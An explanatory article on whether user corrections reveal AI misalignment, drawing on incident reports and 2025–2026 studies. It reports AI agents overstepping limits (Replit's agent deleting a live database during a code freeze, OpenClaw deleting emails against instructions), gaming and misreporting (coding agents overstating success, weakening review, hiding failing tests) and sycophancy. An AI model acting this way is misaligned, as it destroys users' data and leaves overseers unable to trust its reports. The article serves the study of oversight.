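In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing order to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It still deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

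According to Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and acknowledged the agent's problem of making changes during a freeze. The agent had told Lemkin there was no way to undo the damage, but Masad said Replit had backups and could restore the project with one click.

Counting how often Lemkin repeated a prohibition might have given a warning before Replit's AI agent deleted a live database. *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, from Geeks Around Globe, reproduces an 18 July post in which he wrote that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. If he restated the freeze in the chat after each breach, the count would have risen before he lost any data. But his post is a frustrated summary, and outsiders can't tell how many times he repeated himself without the full chat log.

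The deletion would have entered the count only after Lemkin discovered it. He then asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, as Tom's Hardware recounts, and a judge would have to recognise this question as an objection to a broken rule. The number of actions after the first stop instruction seems the best measure for runaway agents, but it would miss the most damaging act in this session, because Lemkin didn't know about the deletion in time to order a stop.

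Users sometimes have no time to give a stop instruction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 54 of these the agent was working largely on its own. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Because the incidents come from press and public reports, these figures don't measure how often such failures happen.

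Wang and colleagues also argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Removing the agent's permission to change the database would have enforced the freeze. The log would then have shown any attempted deletion as a failed command, and Lemkin might have had nothing to object to.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw for weeks on a test inbox without trouble. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway.

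Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut down its processes.

In a log, this looks like an extreme case of disobedience. Yue gave the prohibition before the first deletion and repeated it at least three times, but the agent never complied. The first repeat would have been counted at 6:01, after the deletions had begun. A monitor that compared the agent's commands with her original instruction could have raised an alarm at the first deletion, before she noticed. The screenshot shows several commands after 6:01, but counting them would require the full log. Yue finally stopped the agent by shutting down the processes, which would not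 appear in the log as a message.

It is less clear why the agent behaved this way. Yue believed that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. According to Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, when she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question mentioned the instruction, so the agent could have agreed without having had access to it during the deletions. Conflicting instructions may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something.

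Her orders to stop probably failed for a different reason. OpenClaw halted a run immediately if the user sent the command "/stop" or a message consisting only of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows this old list. None of Yue's three messages matched it, so the program would have treated them as ordinary messages. By default, OpenClaw appears to have held ordinary messages at the time until the current run ended. If Yue was using that setting, the model received none of her orders while it was deleting her emails.

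In that case, her three repeats are not evidence that the model would have ignored an order to stop. An analyst who had only the messages and commands couldn't know that, and would record three ignored orders. The evidence against the model is that it broke the original instruction, which compaction may explain.

Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that the developers soon added all three of Yue's phrases to the list. The whole message still has to match a listed phrase, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* doesn't include "stop deleting my emails". But the longer list should reduce how often people have to repeat themselves, so a chart of repeated stop instructions could show an improvement even if the model hasn't changed.

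## Testing whether corrections indicate misalignment

A correction is evidence of misalignment only if users correct misaligned systems more often than well-behaved ones. Tang and colleagues couldn't test this, because they counted only misalignment that a programmer had objected to.

In a direct test, someone would judge the agent's conduct in a random sample of sessions without seeing how the user reacted, and then look at the reactions. Deleting the reactions beforehand wouldn't work, because some of them, such as "No, let's use dollars", are also instructions for the agent's next action. One solution is to judge each action using only the messages that came before it.

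The test would compare the share of misaligned sessions that contain a correction with the share of other sessions that do. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a correction indicates misalignment. A ratio of 1 means corrections are equally common in both groups, so they are not evidence of misalignment either way. Several studies from 2026 have carried out parts of this test.

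### Worsening mood in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI looked for a signal broader than correction. In the study that Sheahan describes, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) acted as judges of past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The method had three steps:

1. The judge looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse.
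2. It considered whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might have caused the change. It explained what had gone wrong, quoted the evidence and described the apparent effect on the user.
3. Models grouped the findings to reveal common themes.

Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

In one example, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently described a much weaker earthquake somewhere else. The user questioned the answer several times, but ChatGPT insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The judge noticed that the user's account conflicted with the sources, and Sheahan classes ChatGPT's overconfidence as a violation of the Spec.

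In another conversation, a user wanted help rewriting messages that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT warned against asking for money but later wrote the request anyway. The user never complained. The judge flagged the conversation because it misclassified the increasingly desperate pleas in the messages as the user's own distress, so the case isn't evidence that users' moods reveal misalignment. Sheahan calls the flag "a fortunate catch" and thinks ChatGPT probably didn't violate the Spec, although the user may have violated OpenAI's usage policies.

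Sheahan doesn't report how many conversations OpenAI compared, how common violations were or what share of them the method found. Depending on how common violations were, "twice as likely" could mean 2% compared with 1%, or 40% compared with 20%. In the first case, 98% of the conversations with a worsening mood would contain no violation. The share of violations found also depends on how often moods worsen. If moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and violations are exactly twice as common in those, the method could find at most about 18% of all violations.

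It is also unclear how OpenAI identified violations in the conversations where the user's mood didn't worsen. If the judges could see users' reactions when they looked for violations, an annoyed user may have made them more suspicious. Conversation length could also explain some of the difference, since a longer one gives ChatGPT more chances to break a rule and the user more chances to become unhappy.

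The judges detected real differences between models. They found that GPT-5's problems were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve its tone, which was less colloquial, but that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and handled prohibited content better. They also found that GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, honesty and correctness. Nobody had told the judges which failures to expect, and their findings matched public release notes and comments on social media. This is reassuring, but social media comments can't show whether users' reactions track misalignment, because they also come from users, who may be disappointed by a less chatty model even if it breaks no rules.

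OpenAI tested the judges separately on a set of conversations that included real traffic and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 detected problems better than the older model o3, which did better than the still older o1, mainly because the newer models missed fewer of them. Their severity scores, from 0 to 7, were also closer to those of human experts. Today's more capable models would probably do better. However, OpenAI had made problems more common in this test than in real use. A judge with the same rate of false alarms would have lower precision on ordinary conversations, because there are far more harmless ones for every real problem.

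The judges' first task, recognising that a user is unhappy, is difficult. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such a response. The researchers asked several models to identify those messages and measured the average precision across all possible cut-offs. Random guessing would score about 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it read only the user's message, and the best method scored about 33%.

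Some of the missed reactions were very brief. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for a social media profile for a watch shop, replied only "SHORTER". Methods that look for unusual messages generally did better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, and one improved from 20% to 33%. This somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to look for changes in mood, though the dataset is small.

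### Pushback against wrong answers and unwelcome ones

Users may object because an assistant is wrong or because it disagreed with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities using 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief and the user replied. A model judged from that reply alone whether the user was pushing back. In a separate step, a model judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

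| What the assistant did | Users who pushed back when it was right | Users who pushed back when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

User pushback was weak evidence that the assistant was wrong. The likelihood ratio for an error was about 1.2 when the assistant had challenged the user's belief and 1.7 when it had endorsed it. Pushback depended more on whether the assistant disagreed with the user than on whether it was wrong. Users objected to correct challenges more often than to mistaken endorsements, so an assistant could reduce its correction rate by agreeing with users' false beliefs.

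These figures are exploratory and rest on uncertain labels. A second model agreed only moderately with the first about which challenges were correct (a kappa of 0.52). On the 150 challenges the second model labelled, users pushed back about 14% of the time when the assistant was right and 27% when it was wrong, a ratio of nearly 2. An incorrect answer may be a capability failure, so even a high ratio wouldn't show that users detect misalignment.

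Researchers can also run the test with simulated users, which lets them decide in advance when the assistant will misbehave. But Huang's main simulator, a GPT model instructed to write the user's next message, behaved quite differently from the real users. It pushed back against 49% of wrong challenges and 21% of right ones, and against 58% of wrong endorsements and 16% of right ones. In some conversations it even corrected a belief it was supposed to hold. A test that relied on this simulator would greatly exaggerate how well corrections identify errors. Two Claude simulators adjusted more realistically to whether the assistant agreed with them, but they pushed back far more often than people did.

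### Scoring the agent's conduct directly

The research group Transluce measured misbehaviour without starting from the user's reaction. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), it reports on 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff's work. It looked for two kinds of conduct:

- **Overstating success:** telling the user that work is more complete, or better tested, than the evidence in the log supports.
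- **Weakening review:** reducing the checks on the agent's own work without the user's permission.

Overstated success and weakened review have separate rubrics. For overstated success, the judge lists the agent's claims about its work and looks for the evidence behind each one. A claim counts if the log contradicts it or if the agent says it checked something it never checked. Honest statements of uncertainty don't count, and neither do claims the agent could not reasonably have known were false. For weakened review, the judge identifies the checks that applied to the work, looks for anything the agent did to reduce them, and excludes cases where the user knowingly approved. Under both rubrics, misconduct still counts if the agent later apologizes or fixes the problem.

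The judge also marks a case as severe if it has serious consequences, such as unreviewed changes reaching a live service, or involves flagrant conduct, such as reporting success after seeing evidence of failure. This standard excludes some capability failures, such as an agent misreading a result.

The researchers wrote the rubrics with help from a language model, tried them on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading the cases that the judge had marked as severe. They then gave cases marked as severe to a second model, which had to write the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. This procedure could expose false alarms, but not severe cases that the first judge had missed.

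| Sessions with the conduct | SWE-chat, any severity | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's own, any severity | Transluce's own, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakened review | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Overstated success occurred in about a third of SWE-chat sessions counting cases of any severity, but in fewer than one in fifty counting only severe cases. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of work reports, which is close to the broader figure, although reports and sessions are different units.

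The measured rate of weakened review also depends on whose sessions are sampled. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half. The researchers suggest that this user's sessions contained unusually explicit rules about reviewing code, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions required no review, so this misconduct couldn't occur in them. If more programmers set up reviews, the rate might rise even with no change in the agents' behavior.

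Because severe cases are so rare, small errors by the judge could also have a large effect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, for rare violations, false alarms distort the measured rate more than misses do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction. If *p* is the share of sessions that the judge flags, *r* is its recall and *s* is its specificity, the share of clean sessions that it correctly leaves unflagged, then

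true share = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of sessions and has a recall of 80%. The true share is about 2.3% if its specificity is 99.9%, but only 1.1% if its specificity is 99%. Transluce doesn't report either rate, so its figures for severe cases could be somewhat too high or too low.

The judge also read whole transcripts, including the users' complaints. Under the rubric, a false claim is more serious if the agent repeats it after the user objects, and the researchers say they could sometimes judge the work only from the user's reaction. The standard therefore depends on corrections much less than Tang and colleagues' definition does, but it isn't fully independent of them.

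Transluce did not compare its cases with SWE-chat's existing pushback labels. That comparison would be a simple way to estimate the likelihood ratio, at least for these two kinds of conduct.

### How much a correction raises the probability

Even without that comparison, simple arithmetic shows why a correction alone is unlikely to reveal much about rare misconduct. Suppose that 2% of sessions are misaligned, roughly the rate of each severe behaviour in SWE-chat, and that users correct the agent in 60% of misaligned sessions and 45% of the others. The 60% and 45% figures are invented.

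Among 10,000 sessions, 200 would be misaligned, and 120 of those would contain a correction. Of the other 9,800 sessions, 4,410 would contain one. The probability that a session with a correction is misaligned is therefore

120 / (120 + 4,410) ≈ 2.6%.

A correction raises the probability that a session is misaligned from 2% to about 2.6%, or roughly one in every 38 corrected sessions.

The same example helps in interpreting OpenAI's result. Of the 5,470 sessions without a correction, 80 would be misaligned, or about 1.5%. Sessions with a correction would be 1.8 times as likely to be misaligned. This could fairly be described as "almost twice as likely", although more than 97% of the corrected sessions would contain no misalignment.

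The invented rate of 45% may also be too low. In SWE-chat, users pushed back after nearly half of their prompts, so the share of long sessions with at least one correction must be higher than that. If 90% of well-behaved sessions contained a correction, seeing one could raise the probability that a session was misaligned from 2% to no more than 2.2%, even if users corrected every misaligned session.

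Errors in detecting corrections weaken the evidence further. Suppose a judge finds 80% of the sessions with corrections and wrongly flags 20% of the sessions without them. It would flag 56% of misaligned sessions and 47% of the others. The probability that a flagged session is misaligned would then be 2.4%, down from 2.6% with perfect detection.

A narrower class of correction can be much stronger evidence of misalignment if it rarely occurs in sessions where the model behaves well. The table compares three signals in the same 10,000 sessions, again with invented rates.

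| Signal | Misaligned sessions with the signal | Other sessions with the signal | Probability that a session with the signal is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any correction | 120 of 200 (60%) | 4,410 of 9,800 (45%) | 2.6% |
| Objection that cites an earlier instruction | 60 of 200 (30%) | 294 of 9,800 (3%) | 17% |
| Prohibition repeated after a breach | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 9,800 (0.2%) | 50% |

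The repeated prohibition would work very well for choosing sessions for people to read, because half of those it selected would contain misalignment. But it would miss 180 of the 200 misaligned sessions, so it would give a poor estimate of the total. Selecting sessions with a large number of ordinary corrections would find more of the misaligned ones, but would also include thousands of others.

The probability that a corrected session is misaligned also depends on how misalignment is defined. If the definition included every case of overstated success, at any severity, about 35% of SWE-chat sessions would be misaligned. With the same correction rates of 60% and 45%, the probability for a corrected session would be 42% instead of 2.6%. Most of that 42% would come from the high starting rate. Corrections would be no better at separating misaligned sessions from the rest, because the likelihood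 ratio would still be about 1.3.

### Whether judges can serve as the standard

A proper comparison requires thousands of labelled sessions, so LLM judges would have to provide most of the labels. Their mistakes may make corrections seem like a better or worse measure of misalignment than they are.

Judges disagree most when the rules are open to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on about 70% of responses, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 (kappa). The researchers wrote the requests to force a choice between competing values, so agreement on everyday conversations should be higher. But much of the disagreement came from different readings of the Spec, which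 more capable judges might not resolve.

People have similar trouble. For *SpecEval* (2025), three people labelled whether each response complied with a particular rule, and their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was low. The researchers attribute this partly to the high share of compliant responses, which lowers kappa. On average, each person agreed with the model judges at least as well as with the other people. Models may therefore be a reasonable substitute for human raters on this kind of question, but neither provides a firm standard.

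A judge can also recognise a problem and fail to record it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used automatically generated conversations to test an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch, the automated system had caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the system's pass-or-fail check flagged none of the conversations.

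In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the customer's cart or in how the agent confirmed an order. But its rubric had categories only for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalising the service, so it filed 113 of these faults under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check also did not use the judge's scores. This is one company's system, and a better design would avoid both errors, but it shows that low recall may come from the rubric and the software around it. If researchers compared corrections only with a rubric for overstated success, a user's objection to a forbidden database change would seem unfounded.

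Users may also know things that a judge doesn't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by having models revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback. The researchers took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and kept only those that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded matters of taste such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe. A judge then checked whether each revision dealt with the user's complaint.

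| Model making the revision | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% |
| Small (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% |

In another test, a judge chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. For both models, it chose the revision written without feedback more often than the one written with feedback. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. In most of the remaining cases it chose the unfixed revision, and a few were ties.

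One explanation is that the judge missed faults that the users noticed. Another is that some users were wrong, and the judge rightly preferred the answer that hadn't adopted their mistake. The results on real conversations don't show which explanation is right, because "fixed" meant only that the revision dealt with the complaint. The label was also unreliable, with a kappa of only 0.24 when people checked a sample of the verdicts.

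A second experiment avoids much of this difficulty. The researchers took good answers to hard technical questions and planted a specific fault in each one. In one example, they removed the condition from a command to delete a website's inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account. They also generated feedback that correctly identified each fault. The kappa for whether a revision had fixed the fault was 0.81. When only the revision with feedback had fixed it, the judge chose that revision 81% of the time for the small model but 55% of the time for the large one. Its other choices were wrong about the fault, even if the unfixed answers were better written.

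When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed version in 88% of cases where it could have repaired the fault without help, but in only 72% of cases where it had needed the feedback. Models seem to have trouble recognising the same faults that they have trouble repairing. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes of style, which the judge appeared to favour.

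If a test uses a model to judge whether corrections are justified, it will class a user's correction of an error the model can't detect as unjustified, and corrections will seem less informative than they are. Liu and colleagues had earlier described user feedback as a noisy signal for improving models, partly because revisions made without it scored higher in automated comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring caused this result. Their experiment with planted faults makes the argument convincing for faults of that kind, but all the feedback in it was correct by design, so it can't show how often real users are right.

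One programmer collected 95 corrections from 29 of their own coding sessions and classed each as a response to misalignment. The programmer then removed the corrections and asked a small model to find the problems from the agent's behaviour alone. The model detected all five cases in which the agent blamed its own failures on something else, but only a third of those in which the agent had ignored the project's written guidance. A judge that hasn't read that guidance may see nothing wrong. The sessions come from one person, who also decided which corrections were justified, so the percentages are weak evidence about other users.

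Researchers can reduce these problems by giving the judge more evidence, such as project rules and test results, and by having experts check a random sample of its decisions. They also need a large sample. If 2% of sessions are misaligned, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 misaligned ones. If users corrected the agent in 12 of those, the estimated correction rate would be 60%, plus or minus about 21 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be the same 45% as in well-behaved sessions. Transluce's sample contains about 95 severe cases of weakened review, which would reduce the margin of error to about 10 points if the cases were independent. But almost half of them come from one user, so the real uncertainty would be considerably larger.

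## Misalignment that users do not correct

Even a perfect detector of corrections would miss misalignment that users do not correct. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest study of failures that users don't point out, and it covers all such failures, whether or not misalignment caused them. Potts and Sudhof examined 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations, excluding immediate refusals and conversations labelled adversarial or explicit. They call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

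| Result | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user didn't react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |
| No failure | 37,443 | |

Sixty-three percent of the conversations contained a failure. A monitor relying on complaints and corrections could catch up to 21% of the conversations with failures. Potts and Sudhof put this figure at 12%, but they leave out the mixed conversations, which also contain a reaction. The definition of a reaction is broad and includes repeating the original request.

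### How the failures were identified

The researchers found that language models disagreed too often when they judged whole transcripts directly, so they split the work into two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each tagged the turns of a conversation using a list of 63 signals. Fifty describe the AI's conduct, such as a factual error, and 13 describe the user's, such as frustration. Opus then read only a short report of these tags and where the three models had agreed, and decided whether the conversation had failed, whether the user had reacted and what type of failure it was.

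The second stage raised agreement between Opus and GPT-5.4 on the failure label from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.84. Some increase was to be expected, because both models were now reading the same report. The models can also agree on a wrong label, and the researchers don't compare the final labels with human ones.

The underlying tags are less certain. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the AI, but only 0.49 for whether the AI had made a factual error and 0.55 for whether it had missed the user's intent. The models identified user corrections fairly well but were worse at identifying the AI's failures, which the count of invisible failures depends on.

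If the judge wrongly marks a good answer as a failure, it will usually count as an "invisible failure", because a satisfied user has no reason to complain. These errors inflate the 79%, but not by enough to reverse the finding. If half of the invisible failures were false alarms, 65% of the remaining failures would still be invisible.

### What invisible failures look like

Potts and Sudhof sort the failures into eight types, and a conversation can have more than one.

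| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The conversation ends with the user's goal unmet and no complaint |
| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different question, and the user doesn't point it out |
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection with the user's goal |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user catches a problem, but the fix is incomplete |
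| Death spiral | The AI keeps giving much the same output despite repeated requests or corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal is unmet for no identifiable reason |

The most common types of invisible failure were the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap, each of which occurred more often than all the visible failures combined. The judge used the "mystery" label only ten times. "Invisible" is a poor description of some types. In a death spiral, for example, the user has often been correcting the AI throughout.

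Walkaways, in which the user leaves without reacting to a failure, are hard to interpret because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the log could not show a reaction to the reply. The share of failures that were invisible was 79% overall, but 50% among conversations with several turns.

These figures allow an estimate of how many failures occurred in one-message conversations. Nearly all of the 13,189 conversations with a visible reaction must have had several turns. If half of the failures in multi-turn conversations drew a visible reaction, those conversations contain about 26,000 failures, which leaves about 36,000 in one-message conversations. Nearly three-quarters of the invisible failures would then have come from people who never sent a second message. Some may have believed a false answer, others may have found an imperfect answer good enough, and others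 may have left in annoyance.

The 50% figure better indicates how often people let a failure pass when they have a chance to object, but it is more sensitive to false alarms. If half of the invisible failures in longer conversations were false alarms, the share would drop to a third. Also, even in a long conversation, a user who gives up after the last response leaves no reaction to it.

### The update with newer models

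WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. To see whether the pattern held for newer models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 one-message conversations and had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same requests. They report that the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and that the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible.

The lower failure rate is credible, although Opus graded some of its own answers. The starting figure is harder to reconcile with the main results, which imply that about 57% of one-message conversations failed.

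The finding about invisibility is much weaker because it follows from the test's design. A user can't object in a one-message exchange, and the people who wrote these requests never saw the new answers. The researchers chose this format because they didn't trust simulated users to react realistically. That was reasonable for measuring failures, but the test can't show whether today's users notice more or fewer of them.

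These percentages all include capability failures as well as misalignment. Misalignment could go uncorrected more often or less often than other failures. A user is likely to notice when the AI does something they have just forbidden, but it is harder to notice if the AI hides what it did.

### Why users don't object

Misalignment can go uncorrected for at least five reasons. The examples below are invented and continue the story of the shop's website.

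| Reason | Example | Where evidence might be found |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't tell | The agent weakens the password checks, and the programmer doesn't know enough about security to see it | An expert's review of the code |
| The user doesn't look | The agent says it tested the checkout page, and the programmer never opens the test results | The record of commands the agent ran |
| The user leaves | The agent ignores an instruction, and the programmer closes the session and starts another | Later sessions on the same task |
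| The user fixes it elsewhere | The programmer deletes an unwanted column by hand | The difference between the agent's work and the final version |
| The user likes it | The agent praises a badly flawed design, and the programmer thanks it | The developer's rules, or regret expressed later |

Whether users can notice a failure depends partly on the kind of work. In Potts and Sudhof's data, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and often know enough to spot a mistake. The silent mismatch was more closely associated with creative writing. A low correction rate is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in fields where errors are hard to spot.

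Users who could recognise a problem may still not look for it. Baumann and colleagues compared the code that agents wrote with the code that programmers committed. When the agent had written nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of the code it wrote survived, compared with 55.9% when programmer and agent shared the writing. The agents may have done better work in the first case, or the programmers may have checked it less carefully.

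People who notice a problem may find it easier to leave than to explain it, especially if they are less willing to repair misunderstandings with a machine than with a person. Sessions that end this way can also be missing from SWE-chat. Nobody knows what share of sessions are abandoned, but Baumann and colleagues calculated the possible effect on their success ratings, which average 73.2 out of 100. If missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

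Fixes made outside the chat are easier to study because they leave a trace in the project's files. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of agent-written code was committed. Programmers discarded about 30% of all agent-written code, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the other uncommitted code.

Deleted code is also ambiguous evidence, because the programmer may have asked for an experiment, changed direction or removed code that was merely clumsy. Some programmers complain as well as delete the code, so the correction count already includes their objections. To find misalignment that users fixed silently, an analyst would have to look for deletions without an objection and check whether the deleted code broke an earlier instruction.

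### Misalignment that users like

Users may like behaviour that breaks the developer's rules. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it agreed with and flattered users too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so this was misalignment by the company's own standard.

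Users' reactions did not reveal the sycophancy before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that behaviour tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

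OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. Over the weekend it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, so users' reactions may have helped expose the problem once many more people had the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A larger study suggests that people also tend to approve of conversations that could weaken their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The ratings measured each conversation's potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate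 theories that they were being persecuted. In others, users repeatedly asked for messages to send to romantic partners and used Claude's wording unchanged.

Anthropic, which carried out the study with academic researchers, estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Users seldom pushed back, and in the conversations about value judgements they nearly always sought Claude's verdict.

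To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have judged or acted in ways that weren't true to their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told it "I should have listened to my own intuition." The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the models often identified these cases by the user's regret and would miss someone who regretted a message but never returned to say so.

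These ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Users who leave ratings may be unusual, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The 2025 preprint reported that people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality.

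The participants judged the flattering AI more favourably, even though it made them less willing to apologise. It would probably also have had a lower correction rate. In Huang's WildChat study, users similarly objected more often when the AI correctly challenged them than when it mistakenly agreed with them.

Whether this counts as misalignment depends on the definition. Many of the people in the Claude conversations asked for a verdict or a script and received one, so a study that looks only for departures from users' instructions would find nothing wrong in those responses, while one based on the developer's rules could find a violation.

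### Why successful deception lowers the correction rate

An AI that hides its misbehaviour will receive fewer corrections than one that misbehaves openly, and it may even receive fewer than an honest AI. Suppose two coding agents each leave three tests failing. One reports the failures, and the programmer tells it to fix them, which a broad detector records as a correction. The other reports that all the tests passed, so the programmer goes on to the next task and the detector records no correction.

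The same effect can make a worsening system appear to improve. In the earlier example, users noticed half of 1,000 misaligned acts and responded to 60% of those, which produced 300 reactions. Suppose a new version commits 1,500 misaligned acts but conceals them better, so users notice only a fifth. If they still respond to 60% of what they notice, reactions drop to 180. The count of corrections falls by 40% even though misaligned acts have risen by half.

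A user who discovers a deception may correct it, but the correction often comes late. The programmer may discover the failing tests a week later and complain in a new session, perhaps to a different model. An analyst who assigns each correction to the session where it appears would then attribute the deception to the wrong session, and perhaps to the wrong model.

Falling correction rates are reassuring only if users' ability to notice misbehaviour has stayed the same. Researchers can check this by comparing the agent's claims with the record of its work. If false claims remain as common while users challenge fewer of them, the decline in corrections is a bad sign.

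### Estimating what two detectors both miss

Counting silent cases requires a second detector that doesn't depend on the user, such as an LLM judge that assesses the agent's conduct. The judge will also miss some cases, but the overlap between its findings and users' corrections can be used to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They tag and release some animals, then check how many in a later catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how health researchers apply the method to overlapping lists of patients.

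Suppose a judge finds 200 misaligned acts in a set of logs, users' corrections identify 150, and 60 acts are on both lists. The judge found 60 of the 150 acts that users corrected, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all misaligned acts, its 200 cases imply a total of 500. In general, if the two lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases and share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

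| | Users corrected it | Users didn't correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge found it | 60 | 140 | 200 |
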